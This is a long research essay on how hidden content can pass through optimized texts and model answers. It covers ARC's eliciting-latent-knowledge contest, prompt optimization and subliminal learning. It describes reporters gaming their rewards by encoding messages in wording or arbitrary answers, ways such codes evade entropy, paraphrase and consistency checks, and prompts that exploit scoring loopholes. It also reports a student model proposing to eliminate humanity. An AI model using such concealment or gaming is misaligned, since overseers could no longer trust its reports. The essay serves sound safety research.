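The remaining problem is a disappointing result, because people can't reproduce the fit found in the search. Developers can see this by holding back part of D and asking workers to label it using the finished text. In the snow example, f would give the right labels a probability of 0.95 and the workers would give them 0.90. If the wording instead held a list of answers for the photographs used in the search, f would do very well on those photographs, but the workers would do no better than the visible content allowed.

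The workers can still be misled indirectly. When a cue already leads f to the right answers, the data constrain the text's claims less. A plausible but false statement, such as that huskies have short tails, may survive because f hardly uses it. Workers who follow Z faithfully would rely on that statement and make mistakes, and a check on D would catch only those that its photographs happen to expose.

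To save money, developers might run f directly on D* without collecting human answers there. These two changes to the last step would let the cue affect the predictions. f may misidentify a husky on grass because there is no snow under it, and there would be no human label to reveal the error. In the comments, Christiano advised using either separate models for D and D* or one model trained on both, and warned against ever training a model on D and then using it on D*.

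The cue can also pass through an assistant. Suppose the worker has a library instead of a page, and a model finds the relevant passage and explains how it applies. If that model responds to "dense" as f does, its explanation may be that the dog's coat looks too thin for a husky. That explanation is reasonable for a dog in summer, and it cites a real sentence. The worker agrees, and the label on D* now depends on snow, although neither the passage nor the explanation mentions it. The final model learns this dependence from what look like ordinary human labels.

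Testing on a held-out part of D would not expose the problem in that case, because every husky in D stands on snow and the assistant gets those right. To find the problem, someone would have to label some of the grass photographs without the assistant. That is easy with photographs of dogs but may be impossible for the questions that imitative generalization is meant to answer.

### What hidden wording costs

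Whether the search uses hidden wording also depends on how much the objective penalizes it. The calculation below is original and uses numbers invented for illustration.

Suppose first that the search returns the single best text. If a text has 200 places where two words are equally natural, all 2^200 versions have the same prior, so the search can pick whichever one works best with f.

Christiano, however, meant Z to express a distribution and penalized its KL divergence from people's initial beliefs. Suppose this penalty also covers wording. The initial distribution is then uniform over all 2^200 versions, and restricting it to a fraction p of them incurs a penalty of log2(1/p) bits. Fixing all 200 choices leaves one version, so the penalty is 200 bits.

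Spelling out labels in this way can't produce a net gain. If 200 labels are coin flips, f without the code gives each correct label a probability of 0.5. A perfect code raises this to 1, a gain of one bit per label and 200 bits in all, which only offsets the 200 bits needed to encode the labels. If f decodes the labels imperfectly, the result is a net loss.

A cue for a rule that f has already learned takes far fewer bits. Suppose one version of the text in 1,024 makes f apply the rule, so that restricting the text to those versions uses 10 bits. If the rule raises the probability of each of 1,000 correct labels from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is log2(0.9/0.5), or 0.848 bits, per label and about 848 bits in total. The gain exceeds the 10 bits used by the twelfth label. It keeps growing with more data while the cue still uses only 10 bits, so Steiner's hope that a check on the text would sharply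 limit the hidden bits offers little reassurance.

An honest text could gain the same 848 bits by stating the rule, if people who read it would also give each label a probability of 0.9. The search then selects whichever option has the lower penalty.

| Content of the text | Gain in fit | Cost if the search picks one best text | Cost if the KL penalty covers wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 coin-flip labels encoded in word choices | at most 200 bits | 0 | 200 bits |
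| Cue for a known rule, found in 1 of 1,024 wordings | 848 bits | 0 | 10 bits |
| The rule stated openly, 1,000 times less plausible | 848 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| The rule stated openly, 1,000,000 times less plausible | 848 bits | 20 bits | 20 bits |

Hiding a rule incurs a smaller KL penalty than stating it whenever the human prior gives the rule a lower probability than the cue. The prior is meant to keep out these implausible rules. Stating a rule that people find easy to believe adds little to the penalty, so hiding it has no benefit.

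The penalty has even this limited effect only if it applies to the text itself. Christiano's version compares beliefs about the world, and the same beliefs can be worded in many ways. If a single text then states those beliefs, the penalty doesn't constrain its wording.

Developers often use a similar penalty when training language models, to keep a model's output close to an earlier version's. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a post about models that reason by writing text and reading it back, initially suggested that training would push hidden information into choices that this penalty doesn't cover. A commenter pointed out that no such choices exist. For example, if the earlier model was equally likely to write "My stomach is grumbling" or "I could use a snack", a model that always writes one of them is penalized.

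The post's author agreed that any change carries a penalty, but replied that the penalty for hiding information is smallest where the earlier model was most uncertain, and that it would be hard to distinguish from the penalty for getting better at the task. The commenter expected the information to be hidden in the ideas, because language models predict grammar more confidently than content. In a background text, this would favor hiding information in the meaning rather than in odd phrasing, though the choice between two common synonyms is also uncertain, so hiding information there would carry a small penalty too.

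All of these figures assume that f has a usable response. If no wording of the wolf text makes f respond to snow, then p is zero and the cue is unavailable.

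## The 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge

A reader model is rewarded for decoding hidden content if it is trained to be accurate, but not if it is trained to imitate people. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge. In the most common kind of prize-winning entry, one model is trained to answer questions and a second is trained to use the answers. In its objections to those entries, ARC explained how short, sensible answers can carry hidden content and why the obvious fixes may not remove it.

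### The reporter

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report facts it uses but people can't observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the report that posed the problem, describes a hypothetical AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. A predictor receives camera footage and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. A reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. A reporter that works as a direct translator would then put the predictor's information into human terms and answer no, while one that works as a human simulator would calculate what a person watching the footage would believe and answer yes.

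People can train the reporter only on situations they understand, where both kinds of reporter give the same answers. When people mislabel a situation, the human simulator even scores better, like the score-seeking model that worried Barnes.

Researchers still use this distinction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and tells the model how good the oversight is, so that developers can later ask for the answers it would give an ideal evaluator. ARC had considered similar ideas in the contest and objected that a model might behave badly at a level of oversight quality that was absent from its training.

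### The rules and the results

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for methods of training an honest reporter. ARC treats this kind of research as a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a possible world in which it would fail. An entry could earn a prize without solving the problem if it survived every counterexample ARC had already published, so that the breaker needed a new assumption to defeat it.

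In the first round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports final totals of 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the top prize, and ARC had already considered most of the approaches.

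ARC sorted the prize-winning ideas into six families. The largest, "useful to an auxiliary AI", has sixteen individuals or teams, and the next largest has six.

### Rewarding useful answers

This family grew out of a simpler idea, that developers might reward reporters whose answers vary more. When the footage looks the same whether or not a thief has taken the diamond, a human simulator gives the same answers in both cases and a direct translator doesn't. But a human simulator can also give highly varied answers that carry no information about the diamond. It can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that fits the footage, and then describe that situation.

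The prize-winning proposals instead rewarded useful variety in the reporter's answers. A second model, the auxiliary, used the answers for a task, and the reporter was rewarded more when the auxiliary did well. In the most common version, the auxiliary had to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers inside it as it runs. In other versions, it had to predict later footage, defend the sensors, or tamper with them. Random answers shouldn't help much with any of these tasks. If the answers contained the predictor's state in scrambled form, an auxiliary with limited computing power might be unable to unscramble it.

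### Phrasing and invented answers

In ARC's first counterexample, the reporter can help the auxiliary without telling people anything true. It can vary the phrasing of an answer without changing its meaning (the wording channel), or give arbitrary answers to questions people are unsure about (the meaning channel).

Arbitrary answers can earn more reward than true ones because they can carry more information. Suppose, for example, that people ask twenty yes-or-no questions that the footage can't settle, such as whether anyone oiled the lock that morning, and that they find "yes" and "no" equally believable. Suppose also that the true answer to each is "no" 95% of the time, independently of the others. The true answers then carry 0.29 bits each, or 5.7 bits in total. Arbitrary answers can carry one bit each, or 20 bits in total, and the reporter can use all of them for whatever helps the auxiliary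 most. True answers could carry as much only if every combination of them were equally likely.

This kind of code is also easy to learn. The reporter could answer "yes" to the seventh question whenever the predictor's seventh activation is positive, and the auxiliary would only need to learn that rule. But direct translation may require a long calculation to get from the predictor's activations to a fact about a lock.

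ARC thought such channels were available in essentially every case, so the breaker did not have to assume anything new. A proposal that failed in this way received at most an honorable mention.

### Two repairs

Many entrants tried to limit how much information an answer could carry beyond its meaning. Some removed the extra information, much as a paraphrase would, and others asked only questions with a few possible answers. A reporter that can output only "yes" or "no" can't vary its phrasing. But this restriction doesn't address the twenty arbitrary answers, which are already that short.

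For those, entrants required consistent answers. If the reporter's answers include that someone oiled the lock, they must also include that someone was near the door. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible sets of answers. If only 1,024 of those sets describe a coherent course of events, the choice among them carries at most 10 bits. The reporter also has to search for a coherent story that contains the right message, and the auxiliary has to decode it. ARC thought this could greatly increase the computation a code requires.

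### A code made of possible worlds

ARC's harder counterexample defeats both repairs. The reporter chooses one complete course of events that a person would find plausible after watching the footage, and answers every question as if those events had happened. Its choice of events encodes the message, but the answers are brief and consistent with one another, and a careful person might guess any of them.

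Whether this is feasible depends on how easily the reporter can find a suitable story. If it generates plausible stories at random until one encodes the message, it needs on average about a thousand attempts for a 10-bit message and about a trillion for a 40-bit one. The task is far easier if a story contains 40 details that are independent of one another and of the footage, because the reporter can then set each detail separately.

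ARC's example of such free details is what is happening on the dark side of the moon, which nothing in the vault constrains. Developers could avoid asking about the moon more easily than they could avoid asking about tampering. Once people suspect that the footage may be fake, they can no longer use it to establish who entered the vault, when, or with what tools, so the reporter can choose each of these details. It can even choose whether to say that any tampering took place. The reporter was built to answer that question, but it might give whichever answer carries the message better.

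ARC nevertheless awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could break. In its published test cases, ARC already let the breaker assume that human simulation takes little computation and direct translation takes an extremely large amount. It did not let the breaker assume that a reporter can choose a plausible world to fit a given message with little computation, or that an auxiliary can read the message back with similarly little. ARC acknowledged that this might not be tractable in general, and called it "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world". Under the contest's rules, one conceivable failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject a method as a full solution. The counterexample therefore gives no estimate of how often such codes would appear in practice.

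### A knowledge bottleneck

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize in this family for a design in which the second model depends entirely on the reporter's answers. The first model watches the beginning of a video and then answers questions about it in ordinary language. The second model can't see the first's internal state, so it has to predict the rest of the video by asking questions and using the answers.

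The whole system is trained to make accurate predictions. The second half chooses a sequence of questions, so it is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to good results. The first half is also trained on questions and answers written by people, which should keep its language close to theirs.

The argument for honesty is that a human simulator discards information that the second half needs. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a fake picture that will later rip. A direct translator can describe the picture in front of the lens, so the second half can predict the rip. A human simulator describes a normal scene, so the second half makes a worse prediction. Training on videos that take more than human understanding to predict should therefore favor the direct translator. This relies on the proposal's explicit assumption that direct translation preserves everything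 in the model's representation of the world that people have concepts for.

The three proposers listed the main objections themselves. The first half might hide information from people in a code. Or it might remain a human simulator while the second half asks for the raw input and works everything out itself. They suggested penalizing long answers and answers with high entropy, which is the average number of bits an answer carries. They also suggested training another network to tell the system's questions and answers from human ones, and penalizing the system whenever that network succeeded. Steiner had proposed a similar check for background texts. These penalties might make predictions worse, though perhaps not by much if a short summary of the scene is enough to predict from.

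A commenter asked how this would work, since steganography did not seem to have simple solutions. One of the proposers replied that an entropy penalty would discourage spurious variation, assuming that coded answers have higher entropy than true ones. That assumption holds in the example of the twenty questions, where arbitrary answers have 20 bits of entropy and true ones have only 5.7.

But coded answers can have the same entropy as truthful ones. Suppose tampering occurs in 5% of videos. A reporter could flag a different 5%, chosen to help the second half predict something else. Each answer would still carry 0.29 bits on average, so the entropy penalty would be the same as for an honest reporter. The reporter would gain whenever the other fact helped prediction more than the truth about tampering did. The proposer agreed that simple measures like an entropy penalty don't handle the general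 case, and cited ARC's harder counterexample.

A follow-up to another entry, *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, relies on the fact that such codes are arbitrary. Two networks write notes in ordinary language about their internal states, and their notes are likely to contain different codes. Training then pushes one network's notes to resemble both the other's notes and its own earlier ones. This should favor content that people can understand, since human language is what the two networks have in common. However, networks trained to match each other's notes could also settle on a shared code.

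### A later proof about honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates ELK with causal diagrams and proves that feedback on a model's behavior can't guarantee honesty. The model may learn to predict the evaluator's verdicts instead of reporting its own beliefs. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, as long as the evaluator would make some outside it. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training and they follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable model ends up predicting the evaluator's verdicts.

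This formalizes the worry about human simulators. It supports ARC's suspicion in the contest announcement that better data alone wouldn't solve ELK and that training would probably have to take account of a model's internal structure.

It has little bearing on hidden content, though. In the formal model, a question names a single variable and the answer gives its value, so the answer has no wording that could hide a message. A reporter could still encode a message in false values, but the definition of honesty excludes this, because an honest answer is the value the model considers most probable. However, the main result assumes that training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess. It doesn't cover an extra reward for helping a second model, which is where ARC's counterexamples arise.

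### A background text full of unverifiable facts

In imitative generalization, the search that writes Z corresponds to the reporter, and the reader model f corresponds to the auxiliary. Suppose Barnes's instruction book also covers the history of the husky, including which valley the first breeders lived in, whether they kept their dogs in pairs, and what they fed them in winter. The workers cannot check any of this. Forty such details, each with two equally believable versions, can carry 40 bits through the meaning channel. Paraphrasing the book preserves all of them, and a check for contradictions finds nothing because the details are unrelated to one another and to the photographs.

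The contest therefore gives good reason to expect that a long, plausible text could still contain hidden content after sensible repairs. The human prior already works as a consistency check, because people judge whether the whole text is believable, but a choice among equally believable texts passes that check by definition.

An ideal human prior would discourage such padding, unlike the rewards in the contest, because a book without the details is more likely to be true. A reporter can't leave the details out, because it has to answer whatever people ask. Neither could a background text so large that it takes the form of a model people can question. If that model must commit to an answer, both versions of a detail lower the prior equally, so choosing between them adds no further penalty.

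The more important difference is that training rewards the auxiliary for accuracy, so it will learn any convention that makes the reporter's answers more useful, while f only imitates people. No worker would label a photograph differently because the first breeders lived in one valley rather than another. ARC's codes therefore carry over to imitative generalization only if the imitation is flawed or someone has trained f on the correct answers.

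The closest idea in the contest was to reward the reporter for answers that help a human predict later footage. ARC rejected this too, because a human simulator's answers, even with no code hidden in them, are more useful to people than honest ones, since they describe a world that works as people expect. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and left a perfect picture of it in front of the camera. A person told that the diamond is on its pedestal will correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond, while a person told only that the thief has it may wrongly predict footage of an empty pedestal. The human simulator would need more computation to match later footage, but ARC thought that its other counterexamples would then apply.

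The same danger applies to a background text if its training data consist of observations like the camera footage. A false claim that everyone understands the same way can score better than a true one, even if f imitates human readers perfectly.

### Opaque instructions

ARC did not expect the most useful background texts to be readable. *Eliciting latent knowledge* outlines a plan that combines imitative generalization with a solution to ELK, and illustrates it with the deliberately silly example of an AI trained to bake delicious cakes. Such an AI might eventually seize power and force everyone to give its cakes the highest rating. Instead of training it, developers would search for instructions that let people bake equally good cakes with help from AI assistants.

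The report warns that the most helpful instructions might be opaque, and gives the example "Run this physics simulation, it's great". People could follow that instruction and get excellent cakes without knowing what the simulation implied about anything else. ARC's remedy was to solve ELK by finding a way to translate whatever model of the world the instructions contain into concepts that people care about, such as whether people are alive. ARC believed that much of the plan's difficulty lay in this step. Christiano had originally expected the objective to provide legibility, but legibility had become a separate, unsolved problem.

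A footnote in the same report describes a failure that is harder to notice than the instruction about the simulation, because someone who receives that instruction at least knows that they don't understand it. The model of the world that predicts best might keep a familiar element such as "diamond" but change what it stands for. The footnote calls this just as bad as losing the element altogether, or worse if nobody notices the change. A background text with this fault would still appear to be about diamonds, and people would judge its plausibility by what the word means to them.

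## Optimized prompts whose effect differs from their plain meaning

Prompt optimization is the existing technique most similar to the search for Z. Developers leave a language model unchanged and search for the instructions, or prompt, with which it performs best on a set of examples. In effect, they maximize the second term of Christiano's objective, the fit to the data, with the prompt in place of Z. They leave out the human prior, although some methods penalize text that looks unnatural. The reader is an ordinary language model that nobody trained to answer as a person would after reading the same page. Its imitation gap can therefore be large from the start, so experiments with prompt optimization show what a search can find when little constrains the reader to behave like a person.

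### Vectors whose nearest words describe another task

A language model first converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. To produce a continuous prompt, developers can adjust these vectors directly by gradient descent instead of choosing words. People commonly interpreted such prompts by replacing each vector with the word whose vector is nearest.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether the words nearest to a continuous prompt's vectors reveal what the prompt does. They trained continuous prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks and added a term to the objective that pulled the vectors toward a chosen text. They used 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences as the chosen texts. The nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by about 94% on average, while accuracy was less than 2% lower than with unconstrained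 vectors. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, yet its nearest words were an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion. Pulling the vectors toward a correct description of the task was no better than pulling them toward irrelevant text. On a task of judging movie reviews, the loss of accuracy shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

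This is possible because infinitely many vectors share the same nearest word, and the model responds to differences among them that are lost when they are translated into words. Khashabi and colleagues warned that searching through such vectors for a prompt both useful and readable could produce readable words that have nothing to do with the task. The warning applies to Christiano's suggestion that f might take a numerical code as input while people read a translation of it, but not to a search that scores the words themselves. The hidden information is in the trained vectors rather than the text, so typing the nearest words back into GPT-2 would lose it.

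### Unreadable strings with ordinary effects

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary prompts and had Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, write 100 responses to each. For each prompt, they then searched for a different text string that would make the same responses as probable as possible. They started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt and swapped one token at a time.

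The optimization usually produced gibberish. For "Describe the star formation process", it produced a jumble of word fragments around the words "of stars". Responses to this jumble were closer to the original prompt's responses (a KL divergence of 4.4) than were responses to GPT-4's readable guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?" (16.3). The optimized strings came closer than GPT-4's guesses for 92% of the prompts. The odd fragments also mattered, since replacing a single token in an optimized string with a placeholder generally changed the responses more than it did in an ordinary prompt.

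These strings are unreadable and have an ordinary effect, whereas hidden content would be an unnoticed effect of a readable text. Any human prior would give them very low probability. When Melamed and colleagues penalized improbable text, the strings contained fewer strange tokens, but the unpenalized version matched the original better 70% of the time. Part of that difference may come from the search method, since changing one token in a fluent sentence usually makes it less fluent.

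### Searches that write fluent prose

Newer methods avoid the problem by having a language model write the candidate prompts. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, compared several methods on a task with a known answer. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and then tried to recover the instruction from the numbers alone.

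On held-out lists, the average loss (lower is better) was 0.410 with the true instruction and 0.516 with the model's default prompt. The token-swapping search reached 0.470 with gibberish, and with a fluency penalty it did no better than the default prompt. The paper's own method, SALVE, first trains a continuous prompt and then asks the same model to repeat its instructions in words. It builds the text one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that best fit the data. SALVE reached 0.437 with fluent prompts, and 18 of the 20 prompts named the animal. With these prompts, the model named that animal as its favorite 88% of the time.

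The best-fitting texts were therefore fluent, and their effect matched their meaning, as Christiano would hope. A readable instruction had produced the data, however, so a readable answer was bound to exist. Hu and colleagues also tried biasing the model by altering its internal activations instead of giving it an instruction, and the recovered prompts were then much less fluent. In about a third of those runs, the search's candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but a different prompt was selected. This suggests that a more generic text sometimes fit the numbers better than the true explanation.

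GEPA is a widely used prompt optimization method in which a language model reads records of the prompted model's mistakes and rewrites the prompt to prevent them. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) applied GEPA to three tasks whose scoring rules had deliberate loopholes. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions hinted at a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following the hint. Most of the prompts that led the model to exploit a loophole described the exploit in plain English.

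A second language model then deleted those descriptions. This generally reduced the exploitation, but in a few cases the remaining text still indirectly caused some. That remaining text is the closest thing to hidden content among the results on fluent prompts. However, it was a model that had judged the text harmless, and Biddulph and Carroll thought a careful person could probably spot the odd passages. One commenter noted a similarity to imitative generalization, on which they knew of no experiments.

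*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) reports a clearer mismatch. Its prompts told a model to answer questions with only a JSON object, a structured data format. The optimized prompts kept that instruction, but the model wrote out its reasoning first in 26% to 62% of outputs, depending on the optimizer, up from 2.7% before optimization. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 19% to between 55% and 64%. Other sentences in the prompts may have openly encouraged reasoning, in which case the model was resolving a visible conflict. Either way, a reader could not have predicted the output from the format instruction alone. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise advises developers to follow any inspection of a prompt with tests of behavior.

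### Transfer to other models

If a prompt improves the results of a model it wasn't optimized for, the gain is less likely to depend on the quirks of one model. *GEPA* (2025) reports that prompts optimized for Qwen3-8B improved GPT-4.1 Mini's results by 9.00% across six benchmarks, while two other methods that optimized prompts directly for GPT-4.1 Mini improved them by only 5.64% and 6.11%. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) took prompts optimized for three other models and tested them on Qwen3.5-4B with questions about images, where they scored between 71.5 and 73.1. A prompt optimized for Qwen3.5-4B scored 75.0, so a small part of the gain seems specific to the model used in optimization.

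In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) optimized prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 for writing formal algebra proofs. The final prompt solved every problem on DeepSeek, but a hand-written prompt did better on both GLM 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Pandey and colleagues concluded that the search had found tendencies specific to DeepSeek, although the text it added reads like ordinary advice, such as a reminder to use a standard test for polynomials. The evidence is thin, because every score is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests only 36 problems per test. If so, the optimized prompt beat the best hand-written one on DeepSeek by a single problem.

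Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran a larger test with 559 chess puzzles. They gave the best prompts from seven models to other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models. Yet the most successful method for Flash Lite produced prompts that didn't look strange. They were about 78% examples, and the rest was chess advice. *APO-DD* (2026) also found that some prompts optimized for Qwen3.5-9B did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma-4-12B.

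Testing whether a text also works on other models can't show whether it contains hidden content, because it can succeed or fail for other reasons. The gibberish strings that Melamed and colleagues found on Vicuna worked on many other models. On every model except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half of the strings produced responses that GPT-4, acting as judge, gave its top mark. Models that learn from similar text may share the same odd reactions, so hidden content could transfer between them. Sound advice can also fail to transfer, since it can hurt a model that already follows it or applies it badly.

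### Changes that should make no difference

Language models react to features of a prompt that a person would ignore. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, cite earlier findings that reordering the examples in a prompt can change accuracy by up to 30 points, and that minor formatting choices can also have large effects. In their own analysis of about 20,000 prompt comparisons, sensible advice was sometimes associated with worse results. For example, adding reminders such as "make sure to" was associated with accuracy changes about 10 points lower on arithmetic problems, mostly in one dataset. The data are observational, and optimizers may add reminders because a prompt is already failing.

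A search can exploit this sensitivity without creating any hidden code. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) studied small models that predict sequences of zeros and ones, for which every prompt up to a certain length can be scored. Many prompts did almost as well as the best one, and the prompt that scored best on a limited sample was often not the true best. Odd details in an optimized text may be there only because the search had to pick one of many prompts that scored almost equally well.

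Rewording a finished prompt and measuring the remaining gain would show how much of the gain depends on such details, but no published study of fluent optimized prompts appears to have done this. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) includes a paraphrase test, but it rewords the instructions to the optimizer, not the prompts the optimizer produces. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) scores up to 26 paraphrases of the original prompt for each of 120 tasks. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) deletes parts of finished prompts. Deleting the sentence that assigns the model a role lowered the score by 0.074 on one benchmark and raised it by 0.021 on another. But deleting a sentence removes both its meaning and its wording, so the test can't show which one mattered.

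Nobody appears to have asked people to read a fluent optimized prompt and predict what the model will do. Hu and colleagues gave a similar task to a language model, which read prompts recovered from data chosen to make models flatter users or behave maliciously, and guessed how behavior might have changed. Its success rate ranged from 0 to 100% across prompts. For one prompt recovered from the flattery data, which began "It's me, a friend", the rate was 10%. But guesses counted as correct if they matched the trait in the data, not the prompt's own effect, so a low rate may only mean that the search for the prompt had failed.

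### Three explanations for a gain

Suppose a search rewrites Barnes's instruction book and an ordinary language model then labels 10% more of the photographs correctly. The book may contain better instructions, such as a useful description of a husky's tail. The gain may also be an accident of wording, if the model works more carefully when the book calls the coat "dense" instead of "thick". Or the wording may be a code, in which word choices systematically convey different messages. For example, "dense" might lead the model to rely on snow, while another word would lead it to rely on something else. If the search doesn't change the model that reads the book, that model can't learn a new code, so it must already respond to the words this way. Such a code seems most plausible when the same model writes and reads the text.

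The following test would distinguish between these explanations, though nobody seems to have run it in full. Investigators would first score the book on photographs that the search never used, which removes gains from memorized labels or lucky selection. People would then write perhaps twenty paraphrases that keep every claim, and do the same for the original book to measure how much scores vary with wording alone. Any average gain that remains comes from the claims. The claims might still contain hidden information, so the investigators would also replace details that nobody can check with equally plausible ones. If the score falls, the meaning channel was in use.

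People would also read the book, label the photographs themselves, and predict the model's labels. Better instructions should help both them and the model. If the model improves much more than they do, part of its gain may come from something in the book that they can't see, or the model may just remember a long book better.

The investigators would need more than one text to distinguish a code from an accident. They could relabel the photographs according to fifty arbitrary rules and, for each rule, run a search that can change the book's wording but not its claims. They would use forty of the resulting books to try to learn how each choice of words shifts the model's answers, then try to predict its answers with the other ten. They have found a code if their predictions succeed and they can steer the model to a chosen rule by wording alone. Otherwise, the effects may be separate accidents,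 or the code may be too complicated for them to learn.

Small tests would detect only the largest effects. At an accuracy of about one third, the standard error of a score is 2 percentage points with 559 chess puzzles and about 8 with 36 problems. Using the same questions for every version of the text reduces the error in the comparison. For f, the paraphrase step would need little extra human labor once people had confirmed that the versions mean the same, because any consistent difference between f's predictions would then be a mistake.

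## Subliminal learning from text that shows no trace of the trait

The lists of numbers from which Hu and colleagues recovered a favorite animal come from research on subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait writes data unrelated to the trait, and a student model acquires the trait by training on that data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

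### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the "teacher", that it loved owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers in the requested format. They then trained a fresh copy of the model, the "student", on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students whose teacher had no favorite.

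The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through math problems. In another test, Cloud and colleagues used a model that gave harmful answers as the teacher, and they also removed numbers with negative associations. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, a student model proposed to end suffering by "eliminating humanity" in a scenario where it ruled the world.

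*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues could not identify the trait in the data, either by using models as judges or by showing a model the data as examples in its input.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B by training students on 10,000 filtered answers per teacher. One student whose teacher favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's animal less often than the control did, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect.

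A simple classifier could hardly tell numbers written by a teacher model that preferred pandas from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Van der Weijden and colleagues also found that one-digit numbers passed on preferences more strongly than three-digit ones. They had expected shorter numbers to weaken the effect by leaving less room for a hidden signal. How much information a text can hold is therefore a poor guide to how much influence it will have.

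### Why one small step moves the student toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model. They also proved a theorem about a student that starts from the teacher's weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) sets out the core of the theorem in four steps.

1. Teacher and student begin with the same weights. Training on the trait then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ.
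2. The shift also changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs, such as requests for numbers. For a small shift this change is about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes.
3. The student takes one gradient step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. Each weight moves according to how much it helps to close the gap, so the whole step is a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ.
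4. To see whether the step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ. The result is a positive multiple of ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖². This is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative.

The student therefore moves at least partly toward the teacher, unless the trait did not change the teacher's outputs. If the teacher's own change was a small gradient step toward preferring owls, the student's step also increases its preference for owls, even though its data contain only numbers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by tracking the student's predictions instead of its weights.

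An invented example with two weights shows why the shared start matters. Suppose training the teacher to love owls shifts its weights by (2, 1), and its number output rises with the first weight and falls equally with the second. The output then changes by 2 − 1 = 1. To match it, the student moves its weights in the direction (1, −1). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the student's movement still has a positive component along the teacher's shift, since 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1.

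In a student with a different starting point, the preference for owls might increase in the direction (1, 2). The same step would then change that preference by 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, weakening it. Without a shared starting point, the change is no longer a sum of squares, so it can be positive or negative.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not cover the owl experiment, because a teacher that only received an instruction has the same weights as the student, which makes Δ zero. Real students also take many steps, and they train on filtered samples of the teacher's text instead of its exact outputs. Zhang and Chen point out that each later step starts from new weights, where the alignment may no longer hold. In their tests with handwritten digits, students did better as the teacher moved further from the shared start, but only up to a point.

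Sharing a starting point with its teacher is also not enough for a student to pick up a trait if the teacher's outputs barely reflect it. Zhang and Chen trained image classifiers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to match only the classifiers' outputs on digits. Students of convolutional networks, a standard design for images, picked up essentially none of the confusion, but the student of a small network with a simpler design made the mistake about 41% as often as its teacher.

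Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the gradient alignment lasts over multiple training steps. Their teacher model learned to recognize digits. The student trained only on random noise, learning to match three extra teacher outputs that did not represent digits. It then recognized 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

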